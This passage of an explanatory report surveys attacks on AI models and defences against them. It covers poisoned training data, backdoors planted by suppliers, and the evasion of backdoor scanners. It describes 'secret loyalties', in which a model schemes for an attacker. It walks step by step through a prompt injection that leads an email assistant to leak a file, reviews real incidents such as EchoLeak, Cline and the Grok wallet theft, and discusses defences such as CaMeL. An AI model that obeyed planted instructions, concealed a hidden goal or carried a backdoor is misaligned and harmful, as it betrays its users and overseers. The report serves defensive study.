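Smaller experiments gave similar results. The team resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model so that it switched from English to German after a trigger, and success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples used in training. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training the finished model further on a smaller dataset, so that it refused harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Results for GPT-3.5-turbo were similar.

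The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and today's leading models are much bigger, so the result does not establish Banerjee and Aarne's suggestion that a small number of samples can poison language models of any size. The 250 documents trained models to produce gibberish, which the team chose partly because they could measure it without further training. They did get a model to comply with harmful requests, but only by poisoning the fine-tuning data, which outsiders can rarely reach. They also found that further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor. They did not test whether a backdoor planted this way survives the later training that turns a raw language model into a commercial assistant.

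Graf and colleagues combine the 250-document figure with their own estimate of the success rate for comments, 0.13% per attempt, which means an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages. By the same calculation, an attacker who posted only on pages with comment sections would need about 6,300 comments. However, the comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents in the 250-document experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. So 250 comments contain far less poisoned text, and nobody has shown that they would be enough.

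### Whether the poison survives later training

Developers pretrain a language model on general text, then post-train it to hold conversations, refuse some requests and use tools. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether the effects of poisoned pretraining data survive post-training. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then post-trained each model on clean data to act as an agent that runs commands on a user's computer. The attacker wanted the agent to download and run a script from the attacker's website whenever the trigger appeared. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time, so the backdoor can serve new purposes long after training.

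The team compared two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which the attacker must place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which would occur naturally on that company's computers. The team also compared two styles of poisoned document. Some imitated a conversation in which the agent obeys the trigger, while others stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software fix.

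With the prose documents and the file-path trigger, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts for the largest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 13.1% for the smallest. On the largest model, the success rate was only 3.2% with imitated conversations. With the rare string, it was 10.5%, even with prose documents. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

A prompt counted as a success if the agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts. If every prompt were equally vulnerable and the attempts independent, a success rate of only about 8% per attempt would produce the 92.7% figure. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that an agent in use meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. That is reasonable for an attacker who wants to get into any one of a company's many computers, but the measure is less informative about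 an attacker who needs a particular machine to fail on a particular day.

The team also cut the poison to 2,500 documents, using the rare string and the largest model. The attack then succeeded on 1.4% of prompts, again with 32 attempts at each. Those documents contain about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the roughly 420,000 in the 250-document experiment, where the gibberish backdoor worked reliably. This is weak evidence that a harmful-action backdoor that must survive post-training needs more poison than a gibberish one. It comes from a single training run, and a run with 20 times as much poison did slightly worse, at 0.8%.

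Graf and colleagues got a less alarming result when they poisoned models with claims favouring one company over its rival, such as Citroën over Renault. Poison making up 0.1% of the data moved a 1.3-billion-parameter model's preference by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after clean fine-tuning. Larger models kept less of the effect than smaller ones, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found. A likely reason for the difference is that a general preference affects ordinary conversations, so post-training can alter it, whereas the trigger rarely appears in clean data, so training on that data does little to correct the triggered behaviour.

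### Backdoors that efficient tests cannot find

A dishonest supplier has more power than any of these attackers because it runs the training. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, such a supplier can hide a backdoor from every efficient test, and it gives two kinds of construction.

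The first works for any classifier and relies on digital signatures, which exist if there are one-way functions, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The supplier adds a hidden check to the model. If certain details of an input form a valid signature on the rest of it, the model gives the answer the supplier wants. Only the supplier has the secret key needed to make valid signatures. A buyer who can only query the model therefore has no feasible way to find even one input on which the model's answer differs from that of the same model without the check. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help the buyer make new ones. But somebody who reads the model's code might notice the check, so the guarantee covers only black-box tests.

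The second kind resists white-box inspection, even by a buyer who also has the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that draws many random numbers and then trains only a simple final layer on them. The supplier draws the random numbers from a doctored distribution but otherwise follows the method. To tell this distribution from the standard one, the buyer would have to solve Continuous Learning With Errors, a problem cryptographers believe to be hard. A similar construction for networks with one random hidden layer relies on the assumption that sparse principal component analysis is hard, which here means detecting a faint pattern in a few coordinates of very noisy data.

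The white-box proofs cover only these simple types of model. They don't establish that a backdoor in a modern language model is undetectable, although they rule out any efficient test that works for every model. They also assume that the supplier controls the training. A defender who trains the model can draw the random numbers honestly, so the supplier can't use them to hide a backdoor, but poisoned data is still a risk. The proofs don't rule out neutralising a backdoor without detecting it. The safest way to do this is to train a new model from scratch on trusted data, but that removes most of the reason for buying one.

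### Looking for backdoors in a finished model

Real attackers may hide their backdoors less well. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, began a programme called TrojAI in 2020 to find backdoors in models that somebody else had trained. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches.

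Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the inspector has clean and poisoned examples for comparison. In large networks, the traces of a backdoor are too faint to stand out.

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger. For an image classifier, the inspector adds a small pattern to many ordinary images, measures how strongly it pushes them towards one class, and uses gradients to improve the pattern. If an unusually small pattern sends nearly every image to the same class, the model may have a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call this arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, though it needs much more computing power.

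The search finds any pattern that works, whether or not somebody planted it. The TrojAI teams found many "natural trojans", weaknesses that models develop by learning shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker may be able to exploit these too, so an alarm can point to a real weakness even if nobody tampered with the model. For the same reason, an alarm doesn't show whether the supplier was dishonest.

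Reese and colleagues acknowledge that several problems remain unsolved. Methods for images often failed on text without substantial changes, and no team could remove a backdoor and be certain that nothing remained. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection obsolete for large language models, partly because there are too many possible inputs to search. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token phrases.

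A scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026 shortens the search for a backdoor's trigger by extracting poisoned training data from the model itself. Language models memorise some of their training data, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that feeding a backdoored model the special markers of its chat format often makes it reproduce fragments of the poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner ranks these fragments by other signs of a trigger, such as whether the model concentrates on those words almost regardless of the rest of the prompt and whether its output becomes nearly certain. An approximate match is often enough, since part of a trigger may also activate the backdoor.

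*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models poisoned with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The clean sample is small. Even if the true false-alarm rate were 20%, the scanner would clear all 13 about one time in 18. The scanner needs access to the model's weights, and its makers tested it on models of up to 14 billion parameters. They found it less reliable when the trigger leads to varied outputs, such as insecure code.

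A trigger can also be a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a model whose backdoor is triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The researchers let the model write freely 512 times, and only one of the texts was related to the backdoor. They did not run Microsoft's full scanner, but the result casts doubt on its central assumption for backdoors of this kind.

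These results provide little evidence about attackers who know the scanner. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, built a scan that reads only the weights and identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 backdoors in small language models. Khilar then changed the training, as an attacker would, to avoid leaving traces in the places the scan checks. The scan found 0 of 16 of these backdoors, and in the eight models where random noise hid the traces, the backdoor still worked every time.

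### Filtering the data and certifying the model

Developers can try to remove poisoned text before training. The filters that Graf and colleagues tested stopped most poisoned comments, but mainly because they discard most pages with comments. They let through 5.5% of poisoned comments and 7.2% of ordinary ones. Having a language model rewrite the training text removed crude poison such as gibberish, but left in about two-thirds of the false claims.

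Filtering out poisoned documents is difficult because an attacker needs only a few to get through. If a filter removes 99% of them, an attacker who needs 250 in the training set has to plant 25,000, which automated posting makes feasible. The prose documents that Hu and colleagues used also contain little that a filter could recognise. Banerjee and Aarne describe a harder case, Phantom Transfer, in which a language model used as a filter failed to remove the poisoned samples even after the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. In other experiments they cite, neither the trigger nor the planted behaviour appeared in the training data, and the model learned both by generalising.

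Filtering training data by source as well as content helps guard against poisoning. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training, giving less weight to pages that anyone can edit, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to find recent additions. Provenance records make these rules easier to apply, but they don't show whether a comment is honest.

Certified defences offer a guarantee that doesn't depend on recognising poison. In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), Levine and Feizi split the training data into separate parts by a fixed rule, train one model on each part, and let the models vote. An added example lands in only one part, so it can corrupt only one model. If *n₁* models vote for the winning class and *n₂* for the runner-up, *r* poisoned examples cannot change the result as long as

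2*r* < *n₁* − *n₂*

The winner's lead must be more than twice the number of poisoned examples, because each example can corrupt one model, and a corrupted model can take a vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up. Suppose 100 models vote 80 to 20 that a bag contains a knife. The lead is 60 votes, so 29 poisoned scans could not have changed the verdict, whatever they contained. Withstanding 250 poisoned scans would take a lead of more than 500 votes, which requires more than 500 models, most of them trained on less than 0.2% of the data. A baggage scanner might lose too much accuracy, and a large language model trained on so little text would be useless. The guarantee also assumes that the developer is honest, so it does not protect against a supplier who alters the weights.

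### Secret loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne rank planted behaviours by how hard they are to find. Anyone who asks a model enough political questions can detect a constant political bias, whereas a backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears. They worry most about what they call a secret loyalty, in which a model works towards the attacker's goals across many situations and conceals that it is doing so. Because a secret loyalty has no trigger, a scanner that reconstructs triggers would not find it.

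Nobody has publicly shown a model that schemes for an attacker. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models at the time lacked the intelligence and awareness of their situation to do so, and they doubt that poisoning public data is precise enough to create one that would. They consider hostile governments the most likely attackers, but also warn about insiders, including senior executives who can override security rules and explain away unusual access. They think ordinary criminals are less likely to try because stealing data or demanding a ransom pays better.

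They therefore recommend that developers restrict and log access to training systems, record where data came from, and inspect finished models, on the assumption that each measure will miss something. They also want the US government to organise exercises in which intelligence agencies try to break into AI companies' training systems and private security firms try to poison frontier models. The published experiments described here trained models of up to 13 billion parameters from scratch, so these exercises could provide the first public evidence of how much poisoned data it takes to compromise a much larger model.

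## Hiding instructions in what a language model reads

An adversary who can't reach a language model's training data or weights may still be able to control the model by putting instructions in the text it reads. This attack is called prompt injection, and it is indirect when a third party plants the text, for example in an email or a web page. The danger is greatest for agents because they can use their tools to carry out the injected instructions.

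Injection is possible because instructions and data reach the model in one stream. The software around the model joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved material into one sequence of tokens, *t₁* to *t_k*, and the model predicts the next token from all of them:

P(*t_{k+1}* | *t₁*, …, *t_k*)

This formula does not include who wrote each token. Developers put markers between the parts of a prompt and train models to prioritize the developers' instructions. But the markers are tokens too, and the prioritization is a learned tendency that fails on some inputs.

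In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruitment system that uses a language model to score CVs. The developer instructs the model to score the CV that follows. If a candidate hides a sentence in his CV telling the model to approve him, the model may act on it, even though the developer intended the CV only as data.

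### From a planted message to a leaked file

Suppose an engineer at the airport has a language-model assistant that can read her email, search her files and send messages. One of her files lists the alarm thresholds of the baggage scanners. A smuggler wants that file, and he knows her email address.

1. The smuggler sends a message that looks like a supplier's newsletter. Below the visible text, in white letters on a white background, he adds an instruction to find the threshold file and send it to an outside address.
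2. The next morning the engineer asks for a summary of her new mail. The model produces a tool call, a line of text in a fixed format that the surrounding software treats as a command to fetch the messages.
3. The software adds the messages to the prompt. It extracts the text and ignores the colours, so the white letters reach the model like any others.
4. The model continues the sequence. If the planted instruction makes a file search the likeliest continuation, the next output is a tool call that searches for the file. The software runs it and adds the file's contents to the prompt.
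5. Another tool call emails those contents to the smuggler. The model then writes the summary that the engineer asked for.

Every tool call uses the engineer's own account, so the mail server and the file store have no basis for rejecting it. Security specialists call a program in this position a confused deputy, because the attacker gets it to use authority that he lacks. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy by making it check whom it is acting for. But David C argues that language models are "inherently confusable", so designers can only reduce the risk and limit the damage.

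### Jailbreaks and SQL injection

In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, whereas the engineer doesn't know an attack is happening. Developers resist jailbreaks largely by training a model to refuse harmful requests. This training helps little in the email case, because sending a file is an ordinary request that the engineer might make herself. Whether the action is legitimate depends on who asked for it, and the model can't reliably tell who did.

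Web developers often compare prompt injection with SQL injection. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A carelessly written website builds each command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor who types SQL in the name field can make the database run it. Both attacks are possible because a program joins trusted instructions to untrusted text.

The comparison with SQL injection is misleading about how to prevent prompt injection. Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, in which the database receives a command with a gap in it and treats whatever fills the gap only as a value. A language model has no stage at which its instructions are fixed before the data arrives. David C therefore thinks that developers may never eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. He adds that SQL injection, first described in the 1990s, peaked around 2010,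 when many websites already depended on databases and few had protected themselves. He fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into most of their software.

### Where the planted text can come from

Web pages are the most exposed route for hidden instructions. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, point out that both a site's owner and outside contributors can embed instructions in a page. CVs and other documents, bug reports, and code comments can carry instructions in the same way.

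Many assistants answer a question by searching a collection of files, called a retrieval database, and copying into the prompt the passages most similar to the question. An attacker who gets one document into the collection can write it to resemble questions that employees often ask. The search will then retrieve it without anyone having to open the document.

Attackers can also inject instructions through tools, as Gavish (2026) notes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*. An agent's prompt usually includes a written description of each tool so that the model can choose among them. Whoever supplies a tool therefore writes part of the prompt, and that part is present before the user makes a request.

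Some assistants also save notes from one conversation to use in the next. An injection might make the assistant save a false note that the engineer's auditor has a new address. When she asks the assistant weeks later to send the auditor a report, it sends the report to the attacker, even though every message in that conversation is innocent. Deleting the original email doesn't delete the note. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in ten days in July 2026. Their attacks included memory poisoning and an attack on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent.

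### Demonstrations

The best-known example is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot retrieves passages from a company's emails and documents to answer employees' questions. The security firm Aim Labs found that one email from an outsider could make Copilot disclose private material from its prompt.

In attacks of this family, the model writes private data into the web address of a link, and the data reaches the attacker's server when the victim clicks (Willison, 2025, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*). EchoLeak needed no click. Reddy and Gujral report in *EchoLeak* that it also got past Microsoft's classifier for injected prompts and its removal of suspicious links.

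Aim Labs reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity, but Microsoft said nobody had exploited it, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. EchoLeak is still strong evidence that injection works on a major commercial product.

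An agent's warning can come too late to stop an attack. The agent Manus could recognise malicious instructions in an email and alert its owner. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes how researchers at Salt Labs sent Manus a harmless script in an obscure encoding. Manus ran the script in the process of decoding it to read it, and warned its owner only afterwards. The company behind Manus has since fixed the flaw.

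### Attempts on the open web

In 2026 Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a web archive whose monthly snapshots each hold two to three billion pages. Google looked for phrases typical of injections, used its Gemini model to judge whether the suspicious text fit the page's subject, and had people check the results. Most of the first matches were articles about prompt injection.

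Many of the rest were pranks, such as an instruction to change the tone of a conversation. Some businesses asked AI systems to recommend them over competitors. One site tried to deter AI readers by sending them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of pages tried to steal data, and others contained commands to delete every file on the user's computer. Google judged the deletion commands unlikely to succeed, and saw little use of the stronger techniques that researchers had published in 2025.

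Detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no counts with that percentage, so the number of pages may still be small. But a search for known phrases misses new ones, and Common Crawl leaves out most social media.

Later reports suggest that criminals are taking more interest. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools for such attacks. Attackers have also targeted security software. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) describes scripts, found in March of that year, with embedded text intended to mislead the company's own AI-based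 detection. These are all attempts, which are much weaker evidence of danger than actual losses would be.

### Attacks with victims

The best-documented incident of 2026 involved Cline, a coding assistant. In December 2025 its developers set up an automatic workflow in which Anthropic's Claude read every new bug report on the project's public page. Rizwan (2026) explains in *Post-mortem*, the company's account, that anyone could file a report and that Claude could run commands on the machine handling it. An attacker could therefore get Claude to run commands by writing instructions in a report's title.

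The workflow had no permission to change Cline's code, but it shared temporary storage with the workflow that published new versions. An attacker could plant files there and wait for the publishing workflow to load them to get the credentials for releasing Cline.

The researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and got no response until he published it on 9 February. Cline then removed the workflow within 30 minutes, but it deleted the wrong credential while replacing the workflow's credentials. On 17 February somebody used the still-active credential to release an altered version, which stayed available for about eight hours. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the break-in to a bug report with an injection in its title. Rizwan describes that route as possible but doesn't say that the intruder used it.

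The altered version installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that users had not asked for. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of 4,000 downloads. Cline found no malicious code and no stolen user data, so the harm was slight. An intruder with the same credential could have released far more harmful software.

In May 2026, an attacker stole funds from a cryptocurrency wallet linked to the account of Grok, xAI's chatbot. Bankrbot controlled the wallet. It is a program that carries out cryptocurrency transactions when it reads commands on the social network X. The attacker reportedly sent the wallet a digital token that unlocked transfers, then posted a message to Grok in Morse code. Grok translated the message into plain English in a public reply that tagged Bankrbot, and Bankrbot treated the reply as a command.

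OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts the loss at $150,000 to $200,000. Bankr's founder said that about 80% of the funds were returned, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. The exact wording of the attack is uncertain because the attacker deleted the post before CryptoSlate could examine it for *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*. According to CryptoSlate, Grok only decoded a message. The dangerous step came afterwards, when Bankrbot treated a stranger's text as if it had the wallet owner's authority.

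### How often hijacking works

Incidents show what attacks can do, but not how often they succeed, because nobody counts the failures. To measure the success rate, researchers mostly use AgentDojo, a test framework from ETH Zurich. It gives an agent simulated tools in four settings: an office workspace, travel booking, the messaging service Slack, and banking. Each scenario pairs a legitimate task from the user with a malicious task hidden in the data the agent reads. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

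In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the models most resistant to hijacking. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of scenarios. The institute and its British counterpart then developed new attacks for this model on some of the test's office tasks and tried them on others they had held back, where the best one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the test's other three settings without being adapted to them.

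That model is long out of date, but the lesson about testing still holds. The low figure measured resistance to attacks that the model's developer could have known about, and an adversary can use others.

The success rate also depends on the number of attempts. Across five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to running a malicious script, CAISI found an average success rate of 57% on one attempt. When it repeated each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, 25 attempts would almost always produce a success, so some attacks must have failed repeatedly while others worked within a few attempts. A single average doesn't show this difference or how serious each task is. CAISI notes that a rare theft of large amounts of data can be a greater risk than a frequent but harmless email.

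Newer models resist such attacks better. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest, hosted by the security company Gray Swan, in which over 400 people attacked 13 frontier models. They made more than 250,000 attempts and hijacked every model at least once. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which gives the total as 272,000, reports that 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model.

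Even a 0.5% success rate isn't negligible, because if the attempts were spread evenly, each model faced about 21,000 and the most resistant one failed about 100 times. The rate combines first tries with refined attacks and beginners with experts, so it doesn't measure the chance that a patient expert will eventually succeed. CAISI found that attacks developed against the more resistant models often worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was uncommon. An attacker who doesn't know which model an agent uses would therefore do well to develop attacks against a resistant one.

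Other benchmarks give higher rates. *Bounded Agents* cites TRAP, on which attack success ranged from 13% to 43% across six frontier models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, extended AgentDojo to teams of agents and measured an attack success rate of 12.9% across five models with no special defence. These results show that an operator should expect some injections to succeed, but not which models are safest, because the attacks and tasks differ.

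### Limiting the damage

Developers can make injection less likely to succeed by training models to ignore instructions in retrieved text, marking that text as untrusted, or repeating the user's request after it. Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that these methods rely on learned behaviour and can't guarantee security, and researchers have broken twelve published defences with attacks designed to defeat them. David C is particularly wary of blocking known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Classifiers and human approval of risky actions can catch some of the attacks that get past these defences.

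Defences by design assume that the model will sometimes follow the wrong instructions. The oldest is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access it needs for the task. David C quotes a version for language models that grew out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. It holds that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. For example, an assistant reading a stranger's email should not be able to search the engineer's files, because the stranger isn't allowed to. After the break-in, Cline adopted a similar rule that limited any future automation of this kind to reading and barred it from running commands.

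Many users do the opposite. TechRadar cites a 2026 report by the company Menlo in which 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email, and 20% to financial accounts.

Another rule is to allow an agent at most two of three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. Willison calls the combination the "lethal trifecta" because an agent with all three can leak whatever it can read. The engineer's assistant has all three, so its designers could remove its access to outside mail, its access to her files or its ability to send data.

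The last option is harder than it sounds, because an agent with no tool for sending messages can still leak data. EchoLeak got data out through a web address. The third power also has to cover more than sending data, since an agent that can't send anything might still delete files on a stranger's instructions. Designers can also misjudge which powers an agent has. Cline's workflow looked safe because it couldn't change the code, but the shared storage connected it to the release credentials.

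### CaMeL

Useful assistants often need all three powers. Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern, which divides the work between two models so that neither has all three. A privileged model receives the user's request and chooses which tools to use, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools.

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, turns this pattern into a working system. The privileged model writes a short program before anything has opened the mail, and ordinary code outside both models runs it. Suppose the engineer asks for a summary of today's message from the supplier, to go to her colleague Omar. The program would look roughly like this:

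```
mail = read_email(sender="supplier", date="today")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this message", mail)
send_email(to="Omar", body=summary)
```

The smuggler, posing as the supplier, has hidden an instruction in the email. The instruction may affect what the quarantined model writes, but the model can only return text, which the program stores as `summary`. The program has no line that searches for files, and the email cannot add one. Omar gets a summary, which may be strange, and the threshold file stays where it is.

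Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity. Only the user's instruction and other trusted information determine the plan the agent follows. Untrusted data can affect which existing branch of the plan the agent takes, but cannot add a new one. In effect, CaMeL rebuilds the parameterised query outside the model, with the plan as the command and the email as the value inserted into it.

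A fixed plan alone doesn't stop every leak. Suppose the engineer asks the assistant to send the threshold file to the address given in the supplier's message. The plan includes the file and a step that extracts the address, so the smuggler only has to write his own address in the email. The assistant would then leak the file while following its plan exactly.

CaMeL deals with this by tracking where each value came from and who may see it. Before each tool call, the code checks these records against the operator's rules. Here the recipient's address came from an outside email, and only airport staff may read the file. A rule against sending restricted files to outsiders stops the call, whatever either model has produced. The rule would also stop the engineer from sending the file to a genuine supplier, unless she could authorise an exception.

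### What CaMeL costs and what it misses

Peters-Gill and colleagues say that CaMeL is substantially more secure on AgentDojo than marking untrusted text or repeating the request, with a comparatively modest drop in completed tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) likewise describes task performance as comparable. Some loss is hard to avoid, because a planner that can't read the data can't revise its plan in response to it. If the engineer asks the assistant to deal with whatever the supplier wants, the privileged model has little information to plan with. *Bounded Agents* reports that a different system, which checks an agent's tool calls, reduced performance on users' tasks by 8.6 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and simulated human approval.

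CaMeL also doesn't protect the content of answers. The smuggler's email could make the quarantined model report that a suspicious delivery is routine, and the assistant would then send Omar a false summary without breaking any rule. Downgrading the alert in Allahbakhsh and colleagues' example would likewise need no unauthorised tool call. The rules may also be incomplete, and the design trusts the user's request, so it doesn't address jailbreaks.

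Teams of agents create another gap. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team in which one agent coordinated two others and CaMeL protected all three. They asked the team to send a colleague a summary of job applicants over Slack. One agent fetched the applicants' records, which contained a planted instruction, and the coordinator put a summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user. Its privileged model therefore read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. In the Grok theft, a stranger's text similarly gained authority as it passed from one program to the next.

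The remedy is to pass instructions and untrusted values between agents through separate channels. In tests on the extended version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and 0.0% with separate channels. The 0.2% may understate the risk, because an attack written to exploit the lack of separate channels succeeded. Agents completed fewer tasks with separate channels, but the loss tended to shrink as models became more capable and was modest for the strongest ones. None of these tests used rules on data flow, so they measure only the protection from fixed plans.

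The evidence for CaMeL still comes mostly from benchmarks. The published accounts of Copilot and Manus describe classifiers, link removal and warnings, which are easier to add to an existing product than a separate planner and a set of rules for every tool. David C advises organisations to focus on safeguards outside the model, to log failed tool calls because an attacker will probably need several tries, and to consider not using a language model where they can't accept the remaining risk.

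## How a manipulated output becomes a wrong decision

Evasion, poisoning and prompt injection all change a model's output, but an output does no harm until somebody or something acts on it. The baggage scanner's score is compared with the threshold *t*, and an officer then decides whether to open the bag. In an automated system, software called a controller takes the officer's place and turns outputs into actions.

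Each stage after the model can stop an error or pass it on, so the same error may or may not lead to a wrong decision. Suppose a smuggler packs a knife so that his bag's score falls from 0.9 to 0.6. If the alarm threshold is 0.5, the scanner still raises an alarm and the attack fails. If the airport has set the threshold at 0.7 to shorten its queues, there is no alarm. An officer who looks at every image may still spot the knife, but if officers look only at bags that trigger an alarm, the knife gets through.

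False alarms vary in their effects. One at an airport takes up a few minutes of an officer's time, whereas one in a program that disconnects every suspicious computer could cut off access to a hospital's records. In 2003, two accidents with Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes them partly to failures in automated tracking and friend-or-foe identification, and partly to an established practice of using the automated settings by default. An adversary who could cause the same misidentification would have benefited from that practice, though none was involved in these accidents.

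### Testing against an objective

A defender can't tell from a model's error rate whether an attack has succeeded. Allahbakhsh and colleagues propose penetration tests that start from an operational objective, an outcome that the system must preserve even under attack. The objective has to be specific enough for testers to recognise a failure, so "The assistant should be trustworthy" is too vague. For a hypothetical security assistant, they suggest a rule that it must not downgrade or close a serious incident unless a human analyst confirms the decision.

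The testers then work backwards from the objective, listing the model's behaviours that affect it, such as rating an alert or calling a tool, and identifying where the adversary in the threat model could influence them. Before running the attacks, they decide what counts as failure. They run each attack many times if the output varies, and record the success rate along with the conditions, such as which documents the assistant had retrieved.

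Suppose testers plant an instruction in a document, and the assistant rates a serious intrusion as minor in 12 of 50 runs. If the software closes minor incidents automatically, the testers have confirmed a penetration. If it closes them only under certain settings, the penetration is conditional. If analysts check every downgrade and catch all 12, the security objective still holds, and Allahbakhsh and colleagues would call the result "behavioral susceptibility". If the assistant makes the same mistake just as often without the planted text, the problem is the model's quality. If no attack works, the testers have learned only that these attacks failed under these conditions.

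This approach avoids counting every odd output as a security breach, but it depends on listing the right objectives. An airport that lists only "no weapon gets through" would not record a penetration if an adversary halted its queues.

### Flooding the reviewers

An adversary can also defeat a screening system without changing any output about the item he wants to get through. Suppose officers at a parcel depot can review 200 alerts a day, and the scanner normally raises 200. One of today's alerts is for a real weapon. The adversary has also posted 800 harmless parcels, packed to look suspicious, and the scanner flags all of them. If the officers pick alerts at random, the probability that they review the weapon falls from 100% to

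200 / (200 + 800) = 20%

The model flagged the weapon correctly and gave it the same score as on any other day, so a test of its weapon detection would show no fault. But if the objective is for an officer to inspect every flagged parcel before delivery, the attack defeats that objective for this parcel four times out of five.

The harm depends on what the depot does with the flagged parcels it can't review. If it delivers them in the evening, the weapon probably gets through. If it holds them, the weapon stays at the depot but honest customers wait, so the attack damages availability instead. A single day of flooding causes a lasting delay. The officers end the day with 800 unreviewed parcels, 200 new alerts arrive the next morning, and they can still review only 200. If they choose parcels at random, they review each one on its fifth day on average, and the backlog will not shrink until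 the depot adds staff or the number of ordinary alerts falls.

The officers could work faster, but if they normally spend five minutes on each of 200 reviews, covering all 1,000 alerts in the same time would leave one minute for each. The depot could also raise the threshold until only 200 alerts remain, but it would then miss any weapon that scores below it. Reviewing the highest scores first helps only if the weapon outscores the decoys, and an adversary with access to a similar scanner can build decoys that score highly. Grouping similar parcels and opening one from each group saves time, but the adversary might hide the weapon among decoys that look like it.

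Posting 800 parcels costs money and leaves records. On a computer network, an adversary may be able to generate suspicious-looking traffic for almost nothing.

### Errors that accumulate

Some systems act repeatedly and then measure the results of their own actions. In such a control loop, an adversary may not need a large error at any one moment. Let *e_k* be a vehicle's distance from its intended path after *k* steps. Suppose the controller leaves a fraction *a* of the old error uncorrected at each step, and the adversary's manipulation adds a new error *b*:

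*e_{k+1}* = *a* · *e_k* + *b*

If a vehicle carries over a fraction *a* = 0.8 of its position error from one step to the next, and each step adds *b* = 1 cm of new error, the total levels off at 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 cm, which is harmless. But a vehicle that can't observe its true position may have to estimate it by adding up its own movements. Nothing then corrects the old error, so *a* is 1 and the vehicle is a metre off course after 100 steps, or ten seconds at ten steps a second.

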